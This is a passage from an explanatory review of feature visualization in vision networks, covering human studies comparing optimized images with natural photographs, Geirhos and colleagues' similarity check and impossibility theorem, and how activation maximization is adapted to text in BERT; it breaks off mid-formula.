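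The average combines channels with very different results. For one channel in layer mixed4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimized images and nine did with photographs. For one in layer mixed5b, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are few, and these were the hardest cases among 45 channels, so chance may have exaggerated the contrast. Still, it fits the finding that either kind of image can leave out a facet that the other shows.

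### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

The task may favor photographs as references because the participants also had to judge photographs. A person can match the colors, the setting or the kind of object in two photographs without knowing what the unit responds to. Such matching is harder with an optimized image because it does not look like a photograph.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so a test should use natural inputs. Second, supporters of optimized images often say it is an advantage that these images are not limited to the natural image distribution, because they should then show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. That added precision should also help people predict the unit's response to photographs, but optimized images helped them less than photographs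 did.

The replies justify the test as a measure of usefulness, but they don't explain why photographs were more useful. Consider the unit that responds only to eyes, in a corpus where 95% of the images with eyes also show a face. Someone who sees nine faces and wrongly concludes that the unit detects faces will still choose correctly whenever only the strong photograph contains a face. If the weak photograph never contains one, this person is right in 95% of trials and guesses in the rest, for an accuracy of 97.5%. People can therefore score highly with a mistaken explanation. An experiment has to change the image to test whether optimized images separate causes from correlates.

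### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed such an experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that people who know what causes an activation can predict what happens when someone removes the cause.

For each trial, the experimenters took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, with the average color of the pixels underneath. They tried every position for the square and kept the copies with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw the original photograph, the two copies and a set of reference images, then chose the copy they expected to activate the channel more.

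If optimized images reveal what causes a unit to respond, they should help people predict the effect of covering part of a photo better than real examples do. For instance, people who see an optimized image containing only eyes should be able to predict that covering the eyes in a photo of a face will lower the unit's response more than covering the mouth.

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 crowdworkers and analyzed the answers of 50 people in each of five conditions, on 18 channels.

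| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimized images | 67% (68% in the abstract) |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important square | 66–67% |

Participants did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. This was true even of the blurred photographs, which showed participants where to look. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort probably does not explain the low scores.

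Simple rules that ignore the reference images did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gave 63% accuracy, averaged over three researchers who judged what the main object was. A majority vote of the three gave about 70%, but this is not a fair comparison with single participants because a vote pools several people's judgments. Choosing the copy in which the square hides the more uniform pixels also gave 63%. A participant could therefore score close to 67% without learning anything about the unit.

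### Combining both kinds of image

*Feature Visualization* had suggested that optimized images and dataset examples are best used together. The condition with five photographs and four optimized images tested this, and people were no more accurate with the mix than with either kind alone.

However, every set contained nine images, so the four optimized images replaced four photographs. The result suggests that this replacement neither helps nor hurts. It does not show whether adding optimized images to all nine photographs would help, which is closer to how researchers use them. The test may also have been too hard to reveal differences between combinations, since even the marked photographs gave no advantage.

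### How strong the evidence against the causal claim is

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that optimized images give people no better causal understanding than simpler alternatives. Their experiment is the most direct test of the claim, but its margins of error allow a difference of about five or six points between optimized images and photographs in either direction. Reference images of any kind raised accuracy by only about seven points, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile advantage for one kind.

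The square is also large, spanning 40% of the image's width and height, so on a close-up of a face it can hide both eyes and much of the nose. In the other copy, the square sits where it lowers the unit's response the least, which may be a corner of the background. Someone who thinks the unit detects faces and someone who knows it detects eyes would then choose the same copy. Only a smaller patch that covers the eyes in one copy and the mouth in the other would distinguish them. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part of the image that causes the response.

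Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so trials with a small difference lowered overall accuracy. For most channels, accuracy was close to or just above chance. A few channels were easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

Covering part of a photograph with a square could produce an unfamiliar input, as filling in a removed detail can. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's five most likely classes for each image with and without the square. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the squares did not disrupt the network's overall response much.

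Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the 2020 test online with 260 crowdworkers, who were 84% accurate with reference photographs and 65% accurate with optimized images. Reference photographs led by 19 points in this test, where people compared two different photographs, but had no clear lead in a similar online experiment on the same network, where people compared two copies of one photograph. The copies differ only in where the squares are, so general resemblance to the references cannot help much in choosing between them. The lead in the 2020 test may therefore come partly from matching whole pictures rather than from better understanding what makes the unit respond.

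This matching would have to involve more than recognizing the same class of object. The occlusion experiment used channels from the first experiment of 2020, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the natural references seldom had the same ImageNet label as the photograph in the trial. People could still have matched colors, textures or kinds of scene.

### Nine networks instead of one

InceptionV1 may be a special case, because researchers developed the 2017 recipe on it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore ran the two-photograph test on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The nine included InceptionV1, larger convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks first trained on 400 million captioned images, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Over 1,900 crowdworkers gave more than 130,000 answers on 767 units,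 most of which were chosen at random.

The optimization needed different settings for each network. To keep the comparison fair, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped each run based on the relative activation it had reached and searched automatically for the weight of the diversity term. They rejected the one published procedure for vision transformers because they could not justify one of its steps, so the result is less informative about transformers.

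Participants were about 80% accurate for all nine networks when the references were photographs. Optimized images helped less in every comparison with photographs. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the most informative case, because Engstrom and colleagues had found that such networks produce readable optimized images without a regularizer. Participants did significantly better with its optimized images than with those of the standard ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more. Noise in the optimized images can therefore explain only part of their disadvantage.

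Units that were easy to predict with photographs were not reliably easy to predict with optimized images. The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general trend. Like the results for the two extreme channels in the 2020 experiment, this suggests that the two methods often help people predict different units.

Larger networks were no easier to interpret than smaller ones, and the most recent designs were harder to interpret than InceptionV1. People's accuracy with optimized images declined as the networks became better at classifying ImageNet, but their accuracy with photographs showed no such trend. The optimization method may explain the decline, since Fel and colleagues found that it works poorly on newer networks. The study did not include methods developed for those networks, such as MACO.

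The 80% figure also depends on using test photographs with extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply. People who have seen only the reference images that activate a unit most strongly may recognize another image that activates it very strongly without being able to rank ordinary ones.

### A score without participants

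Such experiments are too expensive to run on every unit of a network, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced an automated score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score correlates well with the human results. The accompanying web page, the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks.

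*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as replacing human judgments with a measure of how similar pairs of images look. This is relevant to the objection about unfair advantages, because if a program that compares only the appearance of images can approximate people's results, people may also succeed mainly by comparing appearance. The agreement does not prove this, since people could reach the same answers in another way.

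The score also cannot be better evidence of understanding than the human answers it was checked against. If participants can find the right answer without understanding the unit, a score that predicts their accuracy has the same weakness. Colin and colleagues tested whether this happens.

### Right answers from uninformative references

When the weak references are visible, a participant can solve a trial by elimination. Suppose the weak references all show corn and one of the two test photographs does too. The other photograph must be the answer, even if the participant has no idea what the unit responds to. Some participants in the 2020 experiment said in interviews that they had worked this way, so Borowski and colleagues then varied the use of weak references.

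Colin and colleagues measured the effect on trials for two networks from the 2023 study by keeping the weak references and replacing the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the strong references should have scored 50%.

| Network | Participants | Trials | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
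|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

Both results are significantly above chance. If participants guessed on every trial they didn't solve by elimination, they solved about 20% of the ResNet-50 trials and about 7% of the ViT-B/32 trials by elimination.

For comparisons, the difference in this effect between the two networks matters more than the effect itself. In the 2023 study, accuracy with photographs was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 looks slightly easier to interpret. But ViT-B/32 looks easier when each network is compared with its own control. Colin and colleagues point out that ResNet-50 is only 23 points above its control result, while ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above.

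Another reasonable correction produces a near tie. Instead of subtracting the control result, one can ask how much of the remaining distance to 100% the strong references covered:

$$\frac{83 - 60.0}{100 - 60.0} \approx 0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{80 - 53.6}{100 - 53.6} \approx 0.57.$$

The control shows that a three-point difference is too small to rank two networks when elimination alone can shift their scores by different amounts, so it does not establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret. Most of the differences between networks in the 2023 study were also not statistically significant. The study's finding that larger networks are not clearly easier to interpret may still hold, but its results do not support a precise ranking.

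### What the control leaves open about the two kinds of image

The control used only photographs, so it does not measure how much elimination contributed to the gap between photographs and optimized images. A participant can easily match a test photograph to weak references that are also photographs. Elimination is probably harder with optimized references, because the weak ones look as strange as the strong ones. If so, part of the advantage of photographs comes from learning what the unit does not respond to.

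Elimination cannot explain the whole gap, however. In the 2020 trials with one strong reference and no weak ones, participants had no weak references to help them rule out an answer, and photographs still led by 73% to 64%. The lead grew from 9 to 19 points when participants saw nine strong and nine weak references. Either the larger number of images or the weak references could have caused that growth.

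A further control could separate these explanations by combining strong references from the middle of the ranking with weak references made by optimization, and comparing accuracy with the 60.0% for ResNet-50. If accuracy fell to 50%, elimination would depend on having photographs as weak references. If it stayed at 60%, elimination would help equally with both kinds of image, and the gap would have to come from the strong references.

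This objection applies less to the occlusion experiment, which had no weak references and included a condition with no references at all. People scored 60% in that condition, using only the test images, and this baseline is the same for every kind of reference image compared. A comparison across networks would still need a separate baseline for each network.

### Pointing to a feature or describing it

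Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks in which participants could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. They used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analyzed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw an image made with MACO, the nine photographs that most activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active.

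In the localization task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. The score compares the clicked pixel with a heatmap of that photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with no more heat than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with no more heat than the average. The score is

$$s = \frac{p}{2p_\mu} \;\text{ if } p < p_\mu, \qquad s = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} \;\text{ otherwise}.$$

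A click on a pixel of average heat therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. Suppose 80% of the pixels are cooler than average, as happens when a feature is active in a small area. A click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the image then scores 0.75.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks average 0.35 in this example. They score 0.25 on average in the 80% of pixels below $p_\mu$ and 0.75 in the 20% above it, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. If only 60% of the pixels were below $p_\mu$, the result would be 0.45. The score for random clicking still depends on how concentrated the heat is, so small differences between networks need the same caution as in the two-photograph test.

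In the description task, participants briefly described the feature in writing. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the most active regions of the nine photographs, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. As with clarity ratings, descriptions can score well on both measures even if they name something that is only correlated with the feature.

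The median localization score was 86 out of 100 for a transformer trained on labeled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP and DINOv3. The general-purpose models also scored lower on both measures of the descriptions. Features that were active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to locate and describe.

Every participant saw both optimized images and natural exemplars, so these tasks do not compare the two. In the localization task, participants may have relied heavily on the heatmaps, which show which part of each photograph to look for. The same task could provide a comparison if one group saw only the MACO image, another only the photographs and a third both, and all clicked on the same new photographs. The researchers would have to leave out the heatmaps, because an optimized image has no equivalent unless they calculate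 one.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. Among the six models, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, but the lowest localization score, 71. In the 2020 experiment, participants did well above chance with optimized images in the main test, but they didn't consistently find such images intuitive. When they rated how intuitively optimized images explained a channel's top photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100, the ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, even though the three channels were hand-picked. Ratings of how clear images look, such as those in the studies of *VITAL* and by Zhou and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that people can use the images to predict a unit's response.

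## Whether the network processes optimized images as it does real ones

An optimized image and a photograph can both activate a unit strongly while the layers below it respond to them quite differently. The optimized image then shows one way to activate the unit, but not how the network processes a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a test for this difference in 2023 and published it in 2024.

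They used the class outputs of InceptionV1 because training makes each one respond to a known class, whereas nobody knows for certain what a hidden unit should respond to. If the optimized image for a cat output shows the cat features that the network uses, it should activate the lower layers much as photographs of cats do.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each with the 2017 method. They recorded the activations in 138 layers, counting each operation in the network as a separate layer. They left out photographs that the network misclassified and compared only a sample of the image pairs. They estimated that comparing every pair of classes in full would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

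Their measure of similarity was *Spearman's rank correlation*, which compares the order of the activations instead of their sizes. Each of the $n$ activations in a layer gets a rank, from 1 for the lowest to $n$ for the highest. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of neuron $i$ and no two activations are equal, the correlation between two images is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

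The Spearman correlation is 1 if the neurons' activations have the same order for both images, near 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose that five neurons have activations of 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0 for one photograph of a cat and 6, 7, 2, 1 and 0 for another. Only the top two change places, so the correlation is 0.9. An optimized image with activations of 10, 20, 90, 40 and 0 has a correlation of 0.1 with the first photograph. If its activations were 80, 50, 30, 10 and 0, the correlation would be 1, although every nonzero value is ten times the photograph's. Optimized images therefore don't fail the check just because they activate the network more strongly than photographs do. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which use the activations themselves rather than their order, led to the same conclusion.

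A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even two photographs of cats do not produce identical activations. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put each layer on a common scale:

$$\text{normalized similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}},$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{opt}}$ is the average between photographs and optimized images of the same class. If these are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, the normalized similarity is 0.1. A value of 1 means that an optimized cat resembles a photographed cat as much as another photographed cat does. A value of 0 means that it resembles the cat no more than a photograph of an airplane does.

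The normalized similarity was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. To raise the score, an optimized image has to activate neurons with large positive weights, and photographs of the class activate many of the same neurons.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these optimized images do not explain how the network processes natural images. They suggest this is one reason people predict a unit's response better from photographs. The problem does not arise with natural exemplars, since they are photographs.

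### Other reasons for low similarity

The conclusion assumes that low similarity means the two images activate the unit through different processing. But an optimized image usually has no ordinary background, and its colors and textures differ from those of a photograph. These differences would lower the similarity even if the cat unit responded to the same ears and paws in both images.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in simple features such as texture. But they object that the similarity in how the network processes the two stays low in middle layers, which respond to more complex patterns and parts of objects. Low similarity in these layers is harder to dismiss, although backgrounds contain complex patterns too.

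The position of a pattern also affects the correlation. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 activations, one for each channel at each position. Photographs tend to have their subject near the middle, while an optimized image may repeat an ear across the frame. The same channels could then be active at different positions, and the correlation would be low.

The correlation also gives every neuron in a layer equal weight, whether or not the class output depends on it. Suppose a cat output depends on only 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, and those 100 have exactly the same ranks for an optimized image as for a photograph. If those ranks are spread evenly and the other 900 neurons' ranks are unrelated between the two images, the correlation is only about 0.1, even though every neuron that matters to the output has the same rank. An optimized image that shows only the causes of a response,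 as supporters of optimization hope, should therefore score below 1.

An optimized image can share features with photographs of its class and still have a normalized similarity of 0, because 0 is the level of similarity between photographs of different classes. Those photographs have some things in common, such as lighting and natural textures. Suppose that these contribute 0.10 to the correlation between any two photographs, and that belonging to the same class contributes another 0.20. An optimized image with half of the class features and none of the photographic ones would have a correlation of 0.10 with photographs of its class. A photograph of another class would have the same correlation, so the optimized image's normalized similarity would be 0. Real correlations may not add up this neatly.

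Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network processes optimized images differently from real ones only because they are unlike the training data. They recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to one another than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. So an ordinary change of dataset does not explain the result.

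This control is limited because it compares NINCO photographs only with each other, and both images in a pair have natural backgrounds and textures, even if their subjects are unfamiliar. A closer test would compare ordinary photographs of cats with drawings of cats, or with cats cut out and placed on plain gray. If the cut-outs also scored near 0, missing backgrounds could explain much of the result, whereas scores near 1 would strengthen the case for a different route. Weighting each neuron by its effect on the class output would also help.

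The check therefore shows that InceptionV1 as a whole responds differently to these images, but not that the class output responds to different features in them. It also covers only ten classes, one network and one optimization method.

### Optimized images that pass

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a later version of the check, which uses Pearson correlation averaged over all layers. Conventional optimized images again did poorly. Images made with the paper's own method correlated more strongly, on average, with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another.

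The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, uses Fourier coordinates and random transformations, and maximizes

$$a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\, \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in a chosen layer and $\tau$ is the same transformation for both images. The penalty keeps the chosen layer's response close to its response to the original photograph. With a very large $\lambda$, the image hardly changes. Early layers then score very well, but later layers score worse. A moderate $\lambda$ gave the best results. With $\lambda = 0$, the activations drifted away from natural ones and toward those of ordinary optimized images, even though the search had started from a photograph. So starting from noise is not the only reason that optimized images fail. The ascent itself leads away from natural activations unless something holds it back.

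The result shows that an image can produce both a high class score and natural activations. It is weaker evidence that the images explain what the unit responds to, because the starting photograph supplies a background and the penalty directly favors natural activations. An unchanged photograph would also produce natural activations.

*Feature Accentuation* shows how such an image can mislead. When the method maximized the "school bus" score of a photograph of an iguana, it added bus-like features that the network had not detected in the original, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected them there. The paper therefore recommends marking the regions of the original that affected the score. It also warns that realism does not guarantee a good explanation, and that the penalty could hide a feature the network should not rely on. In a test with unusual examples of what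 activates a unit, people predicted responses correctly in 58.4% of trials with these images and 55.9% with the top photographs, so passing the check gave at most a modest advantage.

Geirhos and colleagues give another example of an image that would pass the check without explaining the unit well. If all the cows in the training data stand on grass, a unit may respond only to the grass. An optimized image of a realistic cow on grass would produce natural activations in every layer, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. They call the check necessary but not sufficient. Given the effects of background and position, it is probably not necessary either.

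### Indirect evidence on MACO and *VITAL*

The evidence on MACO and *VITAL* comes from the end of the network rather than from a comparison across all layers. *VITAL* tested ResNet-50 and four other networks, measuring how often each gave the intended label to images optimized for its own class outputs.

| Network | MACO | Fourier coordinates | *VITAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 66.1% | 60.1% | 99.97% |
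| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 25.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 17.0% | 89.6% |

The network thus mislabels many MACO images, even though they were meant to maximize its score for the right class. Even when the top label is right, the output can still differ from the output for real images. For real images of a tiger, ResNet-50 gives "tiger" a probability of 86% and "tiger cat" 14%. For a MACO image, it gives "tiger" 58%, followed by "apiary", a place where people keep bees, at 16%. The *VITAL* image produces almost the same two probabilities as the real ones.

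These results suggest that the problem extends beyond InceptionV1 and the 2017 method, but they depend on the settings *VITAL* used for a competing method.

*VITAL* also compared how photographs and optimized images of five dog breeds activate ResNet-50's last hidden layer. It projected the activations onto two dimensions, where the photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed. Images from Fourier-based methods formed a single cluster away from all the photographs, while *VITAL*'s images fell near the centers of the correct breeds' clusters.

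*VITAL* would have an advantage in the layer-by-layer check because it matches the activations of photographs. The advantage might be smaller than expected, though, because the matching ignores where in the image an activation occurs. Suppose a channel with four positions has activations of 7, 1, 0 and 0 for a photograph and 0, 0, 1 and 7 for the optimized image. This is a perfect match under *VITAL*'s loss, but the rank correlation within the channel is −0.89. The two images could still correlate across channels if the same channels were strongly active in both.

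Zhou and colleagues instead call an explanation faithful to the network if its images activate the unit strongly, regardless of how the lower layers respond. An explanation can therefore be faithful by this definition even if its images fail the check by Geirhos and colleagues.

### What the lowest and highest points reveal about a function

Better optimization might produce images that pass every such check. Geirhos and colleagues also investigated whether even perfect optimization could guarantee that a researcher understands a unit. They treat the unit as a function $f$ that maps an input, with every value between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The researcher knows the inputs $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ that produce the lowest and highest activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and knows those activations too. They count the researcher as understanding the unit if this is enough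 to predict $f(x)$ for a new input $x$.

A researcher who always guesses the midpoint, $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error if the researcher knows only that $f$ is a neural network. For any network and any rule, some network with the same $x_{\min}$, $x_{\max}$, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ makes the rule wrong by at least half the range at some input.

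A case with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g$ stay close to 0 until 0.99 and then climb steeply:

$$g(x) = \frac{x}{99} \;\text{ if } x \le 0.99, \qquad g(x) = 0.01 + 99\,(x - 0.99) \;\text{ otherwise}.$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so perfect optimization gives identical results for them. But at $x = 0.9$, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is about 0.009, so any single prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.44 for one of the two. At $x = 0.99$, this minimum error rises to 0.49, almost half the range.

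The proof uses a pair of functions that are even further apart. One stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The other climbs in a straight line to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At 0.5 they differ by the full range, so any prediction is wrong by at least half that range for one of the functions. A researcher could not tell whether the activation at 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum. Small ReLU networks can produce both functions exactly, since they compute functions made of straight pieces.

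Extra knowledge about the function helps only if it is very restrictive. Knowing that $f$ never decreases does not help, because none of the functions above ever decrease. Knowing that $f$ is *convex*, meaning that its slope never decreases as $x$ grows, does not help much either, because $f$ and $g$ are both convex.

Limiting the slope can help. If a function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and its slope never exceeds 1, it has to be $f(x) = x$, and every prediction is exact. A limit of 2 is loose enough to allow both functions from the proof. Low slopes are associated with resistance to small changes in the input, so adversarial training helps lower the slope, but the guarantee requires a limit close to the lowest possible one.

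Even for a linear unit, if it has two inputs, knowing where its activation is lowest and highest, and the values there, may not determine its response elsewhere. Both $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ are lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), with the same values at those points, but at (1, 1) $x_1$ gives an activation of 1 and $1 - x_2$ gives 0. What an optimized input reveals depends on the search constraint as well as on the unit. Here, limiting each input value separately forces the search into a corner. If the search instead limits the input's overall magnitude, as Erhan and colleagues did, the optimized input is proportional to the unit's weights and shows how a linear unit responds to every input, apart from a constant.

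### What the theorem leaves open about trained units

The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit but not that training produces such counterparts often, or at all. Geirhos and colleagues defend its relevance by pointing out that the counterexamples are simple functions of a kind that a network could easily learn in training. They leave open how likely training is to produce them.

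Their result covers networks that minimize the prediction error on some dataset, but the proof uses a dataset chosen so that its labels follow the misleading function. It doesn't show that training on photographs of dogs and cars would produce such a function.

The theorem also covers errors on every possible input, while researchers mostly want to predict responses to natural ones. If all natural inputs in the small example were below 0.01 or equal to 1, the difference between $f$ and $g$ would hardly matter. But as in the earlier example with eyes and stripes, the maximum may lie far from any natural input.

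People predict responses from optimized images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the theorem, since a person's way of reading the images can work for the units in an experiment and fail for others. The experiments are evidence that many trained units are easier to predict than the worst case. However, they used photographs with extreme activations, and there is no known way to tell in advance whether a particular unit is misleading.

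If strong assumptions make a function predictable, simpler units should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had scores of how well people could predict them. They started gradient ascent from each unit's top 20 photographs and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step. Units whose gradient turned less at the beginning were easier for people to predict, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, was not significantly related to the scores. The result is tentative, as they acknowledge, because only one of the two measures was related to the scores, and mainly for the first few steps.

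### A short list of exemplars is not enough either

The same argument applies to natural exemplars. Suppose a corpus consists of the 1,000 inputs 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and a unit's exemplars are the nine inputs that activate it most. For the unit $f(x) = x$, these are the inputs from 0.992 to 1. Another unit could have the same activations on those nine inputs but an activation of only $x/100$ on all the others. It would have the same exemplars, in the same order and with the same activations, yet its activation at 0.9 would be 0.009 instead of 0.9.

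Retrieving exemplars already involves computing each unit's activation on the whole corpus, which is enough to tell these units apart. On this corpus, $f$ has 981 inputs with activations strictly between 0.01 and 0.992, and the other unit has none. Sampling inputs from different bands of activation would reveal this difference, which a row of nine photographs hides. Even the full scan shows only how a unit responds to inputs in the corpus, so the unit could still respond unexpectedly to kinds of input that the corpus lacks.

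Someone can also deliberately alter a network so that its optimized images mislead while it behaves almost normally on real images, and natural exemplars can be manipulated too. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on optimized images of a network they did not train themselves.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images for exploration rather than confirmation. An optimized image that looks like fur is a good reason to suspect that a unit responds to fur, but a researcher should test the idea another way before accepting it. They also recommend always combining optimized images with dataset examples and other methods, and running the similarity check on every new optimization method.

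An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems reaches a similar conclusion from how researchers develop these methods. They adjust the regularizers and settings and keep the changes that make the images easier to understand. The essay compares this to psychologists trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked, which does not test a hypothesis. Readable images therefore can't confirm that a network's units are readable, because researchers chose the methods because they produce readable images. On this view, an optimized image shows only the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

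To confirm an idea, a researcher has to make a prediction that could be wrong. For the suspected fur unit, this could mean collecting 100 new photographs with fur and 100 without, matched for subject and background, and deciding beforehand how large a difference in activation would count as support. The set should include fur on objects other than animals, and animals without fur. Covering the fur in some of the photographs would test whether it causes the activation. If the unit responds just as strongly to hairless dogs, the researcher can reject the idea, but the optimized image was still useful for suggesting it.

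## Optimized text for units in language models

Activation maximization is harder in language models than in image networks, because text can't be changed in small steps. A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in BERT. It looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings to its layers. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, investigated how to adapt activation maximization to BERT. They point out that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense.

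### Vectors that match no word

Embeddings are lists of numbers, so gradient ascent can change them directly, but the result usually doesn't match any token. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, showed this for 924 neurons in BERT. They optimized the input at one word position for 5,000 steps and let it take any value.

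The optimized vectors activated their neurons at 42.5 on average, compared with 1.28 for the most activating real word. The average cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the nearest word was only 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The nearest word was almost never the one that activated the neuron most, so it does not show what the neuron responds to.

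Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words produce only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation, which casts doubt on explaining neurons in terms of words. But BERT never receives the optimized vectors in normal use. As with optimized images, the difference in activation may mainly reflect how the model responds to inputs unlike those in training. The study also tested words in isolation, and a whole sentence might activate a neuron more.

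### From mixtures to tokens

One response is a *relaxation*, which lets the search mix tokens at first and gradually forces it to choose. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, did this as follows:

1. Give each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Average the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and run the model on the averages.
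3. Use the gradient to change the probabilities so that the activation rises.
4. Repeat, while slowly lowering a *temperature* that controls how widely the probabilities spread.
5. At the end, take the most probable token at each position.

If $q_v$ is the current probability of token $v$, the model receives the token with weight

$$p_v \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log q_v + g_v}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $g_v$ is random noise. Without the noise, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% keep those weights at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the weights are 98% and 2%.

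Poerner and colleagues tested the method on 160 neurons of Imaginet, a small network trained on image captions. One part predicts the next word, and another predicts visual features of the scene. The optimized five-word strings generally activated the neurons more than the best strings in a corpus. For one visual neuron, the best corpus string, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", produced an activation of 48.4, while the optimized string, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", produced 64.5.

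The optimized strings for visual neurons rarely contained words like "a" and "and", which suggests that this part of the network largely ignores them. Corpus examples could not easily show this, because ordinary captions are full of such words.

The method was much less reliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated a neuron most, but often could not recover the original activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.044 to 0.057 and the sentence became gibberish.

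A search over mixtures of tokens can miss the best token. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and a neuron outputs the smaller one. Tokens A, B and C have the embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9). C is the best token, with an activation of 0.9, while A and B both give 0. But an equal mixture of A and B is (1, 1), which gives 1, so the search drops C. When the temperature falls, the mixture narrows to A or B, and the activation falls to 0.

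Bäuerle and Wexler saw something similar when they let the search change only one word. The best choice was "hands", but the search had already given it a very low weight. By the end, only three word fragments were still options, and none of them activated the neuron strongly. The same technique worked better when they used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, probably because a layer contains far more information about the sentence than one neuron.

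### Swapping one token at a time

The other response keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. Let $g_i$ be the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at that position changes the activation by approximately

$$\Delta a \approx g_i \cdot (e_v - e_u),$$

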